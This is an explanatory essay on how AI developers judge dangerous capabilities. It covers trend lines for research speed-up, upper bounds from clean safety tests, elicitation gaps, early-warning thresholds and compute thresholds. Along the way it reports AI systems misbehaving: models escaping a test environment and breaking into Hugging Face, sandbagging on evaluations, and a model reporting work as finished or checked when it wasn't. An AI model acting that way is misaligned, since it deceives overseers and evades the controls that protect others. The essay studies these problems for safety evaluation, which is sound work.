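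The previous survey, of 16 staff, had been Anthropic's main evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized how Anthropic had conducted the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have recorded a unanimous "Unlikely".

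Five of the 16 participants at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for counting this missing answer as a no and expected a correction.

METR thought the follow-ups could have biased the result, although it had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. I think the bigger problem is that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so someone who had underestimated the model would not have been asked to reconsider. Anthropic's checks on claims about Mythos Preview had the same bias, since a second look could make the model seem less impressive but rarely more.

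METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers. For example, AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people still chose the research direction. This objection also applies to the April survey, which again asked about replacement.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a risky field of research. In METR's view, Anthropic had reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%", along with measures that would give earlier warning.

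### One jump or a faster trend?

Anthropic didn't know in April whether the faster progress would last. The old trend line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos Preview card, scored about one point above the line, or about a month ahead.

If AI had been speeding up all of Anthropic's research, we would expect both models to have improved. The gap between them fits better with an advance specific to Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 is a poor test of whether Mythos Preview itself would speed up research, because Anthropic's staff began using it widely only on February 24, which left less than two months for it to affect Opus 4.7.

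A better test came in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, reports a score of 161.3 for Mythos 5, up from 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. That rise of 2.4 points in two months is about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old pace. Anthropic concluded that its progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate. It argued that if each advance had been speeding up the next, Mythos 5 would have been even further above the old trend line.

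In the invented example, a return to the old pace would put the next model at 133 in month 27. With the breakpoint at month 18, adding that one model would lower the ratio from 3.0 to 1.6.

However, two months was too short for a firm conclusion. Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos 5 ran from 157.3 to 165.4, and the one for Mythos Preview was almost as wide. If the two errors were independent, the difference between the scores would be uncertain by about five points either way. In two months, progress at double the old pace would have added only 2.3 points more than the old pace, and that gap would take about four and a half months to exceed five points. The wait may be shorter, because the models took many of the same tests and their errors are probably correlated. Still, the June scores are consistent with either account.

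Anthropic had other reasons for its conclusion in June. Its unpublished internal measures showed that AI gave a real benefit, mostly in engineering, but came well short of doubling the pace of progress. Its staff also still saw the model make mistakes that a competent colleague would not. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, Anthropic found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't.

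METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and got results consistent with Mythos 5 being roughly on trend. But the tasks were not hard enough for METR to put an upper limit on what the model could do.

By then Anthropic had also found a fault in one of its automated tests, which measured how much a model could speed up the training of a small language model. The test had run on different types of processor at different times. Rerunning it on one type raised Mythos Preview's score by 43% and left Opus 4.5's almost unchanged. A trend line through the original scores would have had the wrong slope even if every model had performed consistently.

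In its September 1 *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still considered the new model's effect on its research to be in line with current trends.

### What a year of data showed

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just under 2, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall," though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

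METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because none of Anthropic's published methods could distinguish 1.97 from 2.

METR read the private report as part of an eleven-week study of Anthropic's research that ended in late October. The study also drew on other internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

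The estimate of 1.9 is very close to April's lowest figure, 1.86, which also came from a breakpoint in late 2025. The 4.3 came from a breakpoint only two months before Mythos Preview, and a ratio that high did not last. June's interpretation also looks doubtful now. If a single jump had been followed by ordinary progress, the ratio should have fallen as the months passed, but after a year it was still close to 2. Several jumps in a row could have kept it there, but that would amount to a faster trend.

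The jumps seem to have continued. In its summary for the November system card, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

METR's ratio may partly reflect how Anthropic scores its own models. When METR included models from other developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

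If AI progress sped up in October 2025, Anthropic published the first sign of it six months later and announced after thirteen months that its threshold had been met. A woman waits about thirteen months to learn that she has had her last period, but Anthropic's announcement also relied on a forecast.

### Can a slope show a cause?

A slope can show that progress has sped up, but not why. Better human ideas, more computing power and help from AI could all steepen the slope in the same way. To tell whether AI was the cause, we need to know how fast progress would have been without it, which the chart doesn't show.

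Steady overall progress also doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI. Anthropic considered this possibility when it revised the threshold in July, though in April it had written that if it detected no overall speed-up, it could be reasonably sure that AI was not causing one. If human-led progress slowed by half and AI doubled what remained, the overall rate would not change.

METR tried to separate the causes using its interviews and data on computing power and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This fits with Anthropic's claim in April that human research was behind the gains in Mythos Preview. The speed-up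 may have started for one reason and continued for another, which a single slope cannot show.

If progress is now twice as fast and AI caused the estimated 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. The version of the policy in force since July sets the threshold at double the rate Anthropic would expect with little help from AI, which on these figures is 2.4 times the old pace. The observed pace, about 2 times the old one, would fall short, which may be one reason Anthropic's announcement depended on what it expected from future models.

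#### OpenAI's figures on research

OpenAI has published much more about how its researchers use AI than about how fast its models are improving. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices.

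These figures show that researchers rely heavily on AI, but not how much faster research has become. An hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents still did very little high-level planning. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per researcher, but noted that its computing power had grown significantly. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, none of which shows how close OpenAI is to the fivefold speed-up in its own threshold.

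The report does contain one good example of evidence about a cause. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59%, while the share going to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Because OpenAI knew what it had changed and when, it could link the shift to the restriction more confidently than anyone can link a gradual trend to one of its possible causes.

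A company could study AI assistance in a similar way by giving a new model to a random half of its research teams a few weeks before the others. The teams still waiting would serve as a comparison group, as men did in the study of lab tests around menopause. The company would learn mainly how much the model helps a team with its own work. Because teams share computing power and build on each other's results, it would still have to estimate how that help affects the overall pace of progress.

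## What does it show when tests find no dangerous behavior?

Anthropic could draw a trend line because its models kept succeeding at more things, but many safety tests produce nothing to plot. If testers give a model 300 chances to do something dangerous and it never does, they can estimate how rare the behavior is under the test's conditions, but they learn much less about what the model is able to do.

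### The rule of three

Let *r* be the chance that a model does something dangerous on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

We want the highest *r* that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, so we set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n*·ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, which leaves

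*r* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate of dangerous behavior were higher than 3/*n*, testers would see it at least once in *n* tests more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound when *n* tests find none, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Events in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
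| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues presented the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. They credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for more than 30 cases. At exactly 30, it gives a bound of 10%, close to the precise figure of 9.5%.

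The bound is a pessimistic figure, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such bounds can mislead when used in later calculations, and recommends using whatever else is known about the event. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose testers check for ten kinds of dangerous behavior and run 300 trials for each, all clean. The upper bound for each kind is 1%, so adding them gives a 10% bound on the chance of seeing any dangerous behavior in a round of ten trials, one of each kind. But the same trials can be grouped into 300 such rounds, all clean, which gives a bound of only 1%.

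The opposite mistake is to count trials as independent when they are not. If testers run each of 20 tasks 15 times, they have 300 results. But if the model behaves the same way every time it sees a given task, only 20 of those results are independent, and the bound is about 14%.

### How long would a flight computer have to run?

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before it came up in AI. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends this requirement as reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. However, it is difficult to show that a system meets the requirement.

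In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long the testing would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

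Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the records of a program whose chance of failing on a given input had dropped from 98% to under 0.1% as engineers removed bugs. The engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testing for almost 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

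A software fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long stretch without failures before they can trust the repaired program, much as a new period restarts the twelve-month count for menopause. A developer that retrains a model after testers find a dangerous answer also needs another long stretch of testing without failures before trusting the new version.

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what someone with no other information should expect from a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it lasts for a further time *t* is

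*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure and only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. The engineers would need to have already observed a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. Anyone who claims more confidence than this needs other evidence, such as experience with very similar systems.

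Computers later became fast enough for long simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and wrote that other doubts then became more important, including whether the test setup could be trusted. They also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that no test could ever support a claim beyond some fixed number. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can gather.

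AI developers can run many trials, but their products also get heavy use. If people send a model a billion requests a day, testers would need three billion trials without a dangerous answer to be confident that it gives no more than about one a day. That is three days of the product's traffic, and a person or program would have to check every answer.

### Using the near misses

The rule of three uses only whether an event happened. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same number of requests by measuring how close each one came to producing the behavior.

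A language model's answers vary, so a request may get a dangerous answer only once in 1,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a dangerous answer the request's *elicitation probability*, which is 0.1% in this example. A tester who samples one answer would probably record this request as safe. The researchers could often compute the elicitation probability from the probabilities the model assigns to words, without sampling thousands of answers.

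They then looked at the riskiest requests. Let *p*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Their method assumes that for large *n*

−ln *p*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *c* and *k* are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−4, and one in 1,000 is above 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, one request in 10,000 will be above 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, and one in 100,000 will be above 10^−1.69, or 2%. Testers who tried only 1,000 requests can therefore predict that wider use will turn up much riskier ones.

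Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. In their tests on the single riskiest request, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

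A factor of ten is a wide margin, and a forecast from ten requests depends heavily on which ten were in the test. Still, these forecasts are a real improvement on counting zeros. Their main limitation is that they assume the test cases resemble real use, as Littlewood and Strigini also had to assume for aircraft software. The forecasts cover people who keep sending the same kinds of request, but not an attacker who learns from each refusal and tries something new.

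### A limit on behavior, not on ability

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, gives a good example of a test that found no dangerous behavior in Astra. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach and built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

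The announcement does not give the number of tests. With 100 tests, the rate could still be as high as 3%, and with 1,000 it could be 0.3%. Clean tests of this kind are evidence about what Astra tends to do when it has the opportunity, but no number of them would show that it was unable to attack those systems. In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and taken full control of an operating system when experts asked it to try.

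Tests of ability have a different weakness. The testers want the model to succeed, but a failure may only mean that they gave it too little help. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how the testers elicited that ability. If 300 attempts at a break-in all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate only for that model with those tools, that budget and those instructions. More attempts with the same setup would not reveal an ability that needs a different setup.

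#### How much can better elicitation add?

Stronger elicitation can nearly double a model's score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks on a software repair test with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. A company that had set its threshold at 50% would have reached opposite conclusions from the two results.

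Test results also depend on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can use on each task. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the limit from one million to ten million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Models solved around 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only when they could use ten million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. Testers who stopped at one million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve any of those tasks.

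AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on hacking tasks. Suppose a doubling adds four points. Going from one million tokens to ten million adds about 13 points, and going from ten million to 100 million adds another 13 but costs ten times as much. Testers will run out of money while the score is still rising, and if tokens become cheaper, an attacker can later afford a larger token budget than the developer could. AISI cautions that it ran too few trials to estimate the true success rates precisely.

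But raising the token limit doesn't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), doubling the limit from 2.5 million to five million tokens made hardly any difference to one model's results on a set of hacking tasks. The model had often reached the original limit, but it was using tokens without getting closer to a solution. Failure at the higher limit is better evidence of inability than failure at a low one, because a shortage of tokens is a less likely explanation, though the evidence applies only to the model with the tools it had.

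#### Tools that come later

Even if a developer leaves a model unchanged after testing, other people will build new software around it. Six months later, users may have better ways to divide a task into steps, check the model's work or connect it to other programs. *Frontier Lag* cites 2024 work in which METR found that, on some tasks, changes in elicitation made much more difference than switching from one model version to another.

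This is why OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound. Under its Preparedness Framework, it also keeps track of new techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, reassesses its tests as needed, and matches its testing effort to the access people will have to the model. If it planned to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, it would also test versions it had trained further, because anyone who downloaded the weights could train the model further too.

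Published results often lag well behind the best available systems. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that Gringras and Salahshoor audited 4,766 papers that evaluate language models and found a median gap of 10.85 points on Epoch's capabilities index between what the papers tested and the best available at the time. On Anthropic's similar index, models used to take more than nine months to gain that much. A typical paper's finding that language models cannot do something is therefore probably based on a setup that was out of date before the paper came out.

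#### Refusal training as a mask

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this can hide an ability, just as hormonal contraception can hide a working ovary. Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but on OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. A test that judged ability by how often each model helped would therefore rank Astra lower.

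OpenAI avoids this problem by testing a version that rarely refuses. Outside testers who have only the public product cannot do this, so their clean results may show only that the safeguards work. Such a result also no longer holds once someone gets past those safeguards. If each request independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, someone who sent ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI has filters and account checks behind the refusals, so the real chance should be lower, but the model still has the underlying ability when one of these layers fails.

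### When a model performs differently in tests

All these problems come from the testers' methods or the model's training to refuse. A model may also perform worse in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI calls this *sandbagging* and tracks it as a research category, because it would undermine the tests that the company's other decisions depend on.

If a model performs below its ability in every test, running more trials does not correct the error. With 3,000 failures instead of 300, the rule of three gives a tighter upper bound on how often the model succeeds in tests, but not on how often it could succeed at full ability.

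OpenAI's framework offers two remedies for sandbagging. The company can find a way of testing that overcomes it, or use "a conservative upper bound" on the results the model would have achieved without it. The framework doesn't include a method for calculating that bound. One possible method is to use the model's performance on comparable tasks where nobody suspects sandbagging. If a model solved 70% of ordinary programming tasks but only 40% of hacking tasks of similar difficulty, the company could treat its hacking score as 70%. If the threshold was 60%, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

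This seems a sensible default, although it will sometimes put strong safeguards on a model that didn't need them. It also works only if someone notices the discrepancy and has at least some results they can trust. If the model held back on the comparison tasks as well, the upper bound would be too low.

In July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, several experts told Nolan (2026) that the models appeared to have already reached OpenAI's Critical threshold (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). OpenAI did not say at the time whether they had, but in August it stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models as High, not Critical, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved.

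The threshold's wording can support both views. It requires working exploits "of all severity levels" for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and Tyler Johnson, one of the critics Nolan interviewed, acknowledged that the breach might not have met that condition. Earlier tests had not falsely ruled out the danger either. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that benchmarks and expert assessments had already led Epoch AI to expect that the best models could carry out this kind of attack. The problem was less in measuring the ability than in taking the precautions that should have followed.

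### What inability arguments can still establish

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind for AI is an *inability argument*, an argument that a model could not cause the harm even if nothing stopped it. OpenAI made this argument in April 2025, writing that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Its framework still lists a model's inability to carry out tasks autonomously as one possible reason to believe the model won't cause severe harm by itself.

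An inability argument can be convincing when a model scores far below the level considered dangerous. Suppose a company treats 60% on some test as a sign of danger. If later elicitation added 29 points, the gain in the software repair example, a model that scored 3% with good tools and a large budget would still reach only about 32%. A model that scored 45% would reach 74%, and the argument would fail. The 29 points come from one model on one test, so a careful company would allow for a larger gain.

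The choice of task matters as much as the margin. If a model fails at a task that is easier than the dangerous act and that the act requires, this is much stronger evidence that it can't carry out the act than failure at a harder task, since a model that fails the harder task might still manage the act. For example, if a model cannot exploit a software flaw even after testers have shown it where the flaw is, it is unlikely to find and exploit such flaws by itself. However, a model that passes the easier test may still be unable to carry out the dangerous act.

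A sound inability argument also has one advantage over a low failure rate. In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it contains no faults at all. Even rare failures add up with use. At a rate of one failure per million uses, a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. But if a company is justifiably 95% confident that a model lacks an ability altogether, the chance that the model will ever use that ability is at most 5%, however many times people use the model. A 5% chance of catastrophe is still far too high, and the company could lower it only with different and better attempts to draw the ability out.

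The argument needs a stated scope that covers the version of the model, the tools, the budget and whether users can train the model further. It also needs an expiry date, because the tools improve. However, if OpenAI has found that a model falls below its High threshold, it ordinarily requires no further safety measures for smaller or adjusted versions of that model, unless it has reason to believe they have become significantly more capable. This is reasonable for a compressed copy, which should be no more capable than the original. It is riskier for a version with additional training, which may no longer be similar enough to the original for the same conclusion to apply.

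OpenAI can't argue that Astra is unable to hack, because it has watched the model do it. It must instead argue that malicious users cannot get past the refusals, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have full access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise relies on alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The rule of three applies to these arguments because they are about how often something goes wrong.

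## What does waiting cost while AI improves, and what is done instead?

Waiting a year to confirm menopause usually does a woman little harm. Her ovaries have been declining for decades, and if hot flushes trouble her during that year, her doctor can treat them without knowing whether she has had her last period. She may use contraception for a few months longer than she needed to. The wait is a problem mainly for women whose treatment depends on whether they have reached menopause, such as breast cancer patients who might take an aromatase inhibitor.

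AI changes much faster. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A twelve-month window would cover about 3.3 doublings, roughly a tenfold rise. The best public models in the update could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. If the trend held for a year, their successors would manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

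| Length of the wait | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 3 months | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 6 months | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 12 months | 3.3× | 10× |
| 24 months | 11× | 100× |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) cites the seven-month figure as METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. At that pace, a year's wait covered about a threefold rise. Six months now covers the same rise, so a fixed waiting period allows a larger rise as progress speeds up.

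Such fast growth in the length of tasks that models can do is a reason to wait less than the formula for the best window suggests, though a model that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous.

Very short waits are still practical. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. At the current pace, time horizons grow by about 9% in that time.

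### Every new model restarts the window

A woman has the same ovaries throughout her twelve months, whereas Anthropic released three Fable models between June and November 2026, or one every two and a half months. If the one-year window applies to a single model, each release restarts it. If releases came at random at this average rate, Anthropic would wait about 25 years for its first twelve months without a new model. Companies plan their releases, so the 25-year figure is only illustrative, but a one-year window would almost never finish.

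The company could instead let the window continue from one model to the next, but it would then be using evidence about an old model to judge a new one. If the June model could help a novice make a weapon, the November model very probably can too, but the November model might be able to even if the June model couldn't.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to measure biological risk directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this kind of test, in which novices, some with a model's help and some without, only simulate the main steps of an attack.

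In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models were in the "zone of ambiguity" for biology, because they passed most of the tests it could run quickly, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials. Those results were ambiguous too, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

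Suppose a six-month trial finds that a model gave novices no help. At the current pace, the best models at the end of the trial can do tasks about three times as long as the best ones at the start, and few people still use the model that the trial cleared. A slow study can therefore confirm that current models are dangerous, but it can hardly ever show that they are safe.

### Acting on doubt

Anthropic and OpenAI have both dealt with this delay by strengthening their safeguards once they can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. They find out later, if at all, whether it had. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold "even in the absence of direct evidence". It adds that some of its tests can help rule out a crossing, but that passing them does not prove a model has crossed.

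A simple calculation supports this approach. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *c* the monthly cost of the safeguards, and *H* the monthly harm that a dangerous model would do without them. If the safeguards work, they are worth their cost when

*p* > *c*/*H*

If the harm would be 20 times as bad as the burden of a precaution, a 5% chance of danger is enough to justify the precaution. The woman who used contraception until she was about 97% sure of menopause followed the same principle, since she thought even a 3% chance of being fertile was reason to continue.

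#### Anthropic in May 2025

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The safeguards were designed mainly to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could help such people enough to require the safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

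Nine months later, Anthropic still had no clear verdict on its models' biological abilities. If it had waited for one, it would have released a series of stronger models under weaker safeguards in the meantime. But nobody knows whether the original decision was a false alarm, so the decision is little evidence of how accurate this approach is.

#### OpenAI in August 2026

OpenAI's decision on Astra is more informative, because a verdict followed within a month.

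| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | After its models broke into Hugging Face, paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| August 6 | Concluded from a few days of tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
| August 7 | Announced this, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and extended monitoring to all its uses of Astra with tools |
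| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that run under new safety and security requirements |
| September 1 | Declared that Astra met the Critical threshold |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws, could have come partly from memory. OpenAI therefore built a later version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. These results and the experts' tests on a well-protected browser and operating system convinced OpenAI that Astra had crossed the threshold.

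The precaution was justified in this case, and OpenAI took it 25 days before announcing a verdict. But the threshold rule wasn't the only reason for the pauses. OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face breach, and some of the restrictions began before it had any doubts about Astra. It restarted its largest run because the new protections were in place, not because it had found the model harmless.

OpenAI applies the same principle to individual alerts. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This window is also fixed, but here uncertainty at the end leads to more caution.

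A company that acts when it can't rule out a dangerous capability avoids waiting too long for confirmation, but it will sometimes act on a false alarm. This approach also depends on tests that can raise doubt in time, so a company that tests poorly may never see a reason to act.

### A warning line below the real one

Google DeepMind sets a warning line that a model is expected to cross before it becomes dangerous. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, calls the dangerous levels Critical Capability Levels and adds early-warning tests for them. If a model crosses the warning line, the company assumes it might reach the critical level before the next round of testing and prepares its response. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the warning line for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, and that the company had sped up its work on safeguards.

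The gap between the two lines has to cover the time between rounds of testing and the time it takes to build the safeguards. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours, tests are three months apart, and the safeguards take another three months. If horizons double every *d* months, the warning line should be at

100 / 2^(6/*d*) hours

To give six months' warning, the line has to be at 55 hours if the doubling time is seven months, or 32 hours if it is 3.6 months. A company that set its line at 55 hours and never moved it would now get about three months' warning.

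A sudden jump in capability shortens the warning further. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, and another jump of that size would use up most of a six-month margin. A large enough jump would put a model past both lines between two tests.

Lowering the line gives more warning but also more false alarms, because some models will pass it long before any model reaches the dangerous level. Similarly, the 60-day gap between periods is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't predict the date of the last period well. False alarms are a fairly small burden as long as the company only has to prepare.

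### Training compute

A regulator can act even earlier by looking at the amount of computation used in training instead of testing for danger. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A developer can estimate this number before training starts. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding the threshold or learning that it will, and it can argue that its model is an exception.

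According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, this was a reasonable proxy when officials drafted the law. At the time, pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, took 90–99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced stronger models. Developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, such as training one model on another's outputs or rewarding good reasoning, and the rules often don't count the compute these methods use. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on pretraining would have trouble with models that improve by reasoning for longer when people use them.

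On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is evidence that a compute threshold can miss strong models. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) adds that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's AI law, but has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thought Anthropic trained its models more efficiently.

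The disclosure also matters for proposals to enforce an international agreement by monitoring large computing clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) worried that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train a dangerous model, if they weren't already. Another user replied that McCandlish had said "most", so the strongest Claude models may well have used more.

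Even a lower compute threshold will not work for long unless regulators keep lowering it. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about two years, so Anthropic's tenfold reduction would make up for about two years of progress. Compute is quick to calculate because the calculation leaves out what the model can do. For the same reason, the threshold would miss efficient models with dangerous abilities and continue to catch large, inefficient models without them.

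### Time horizon

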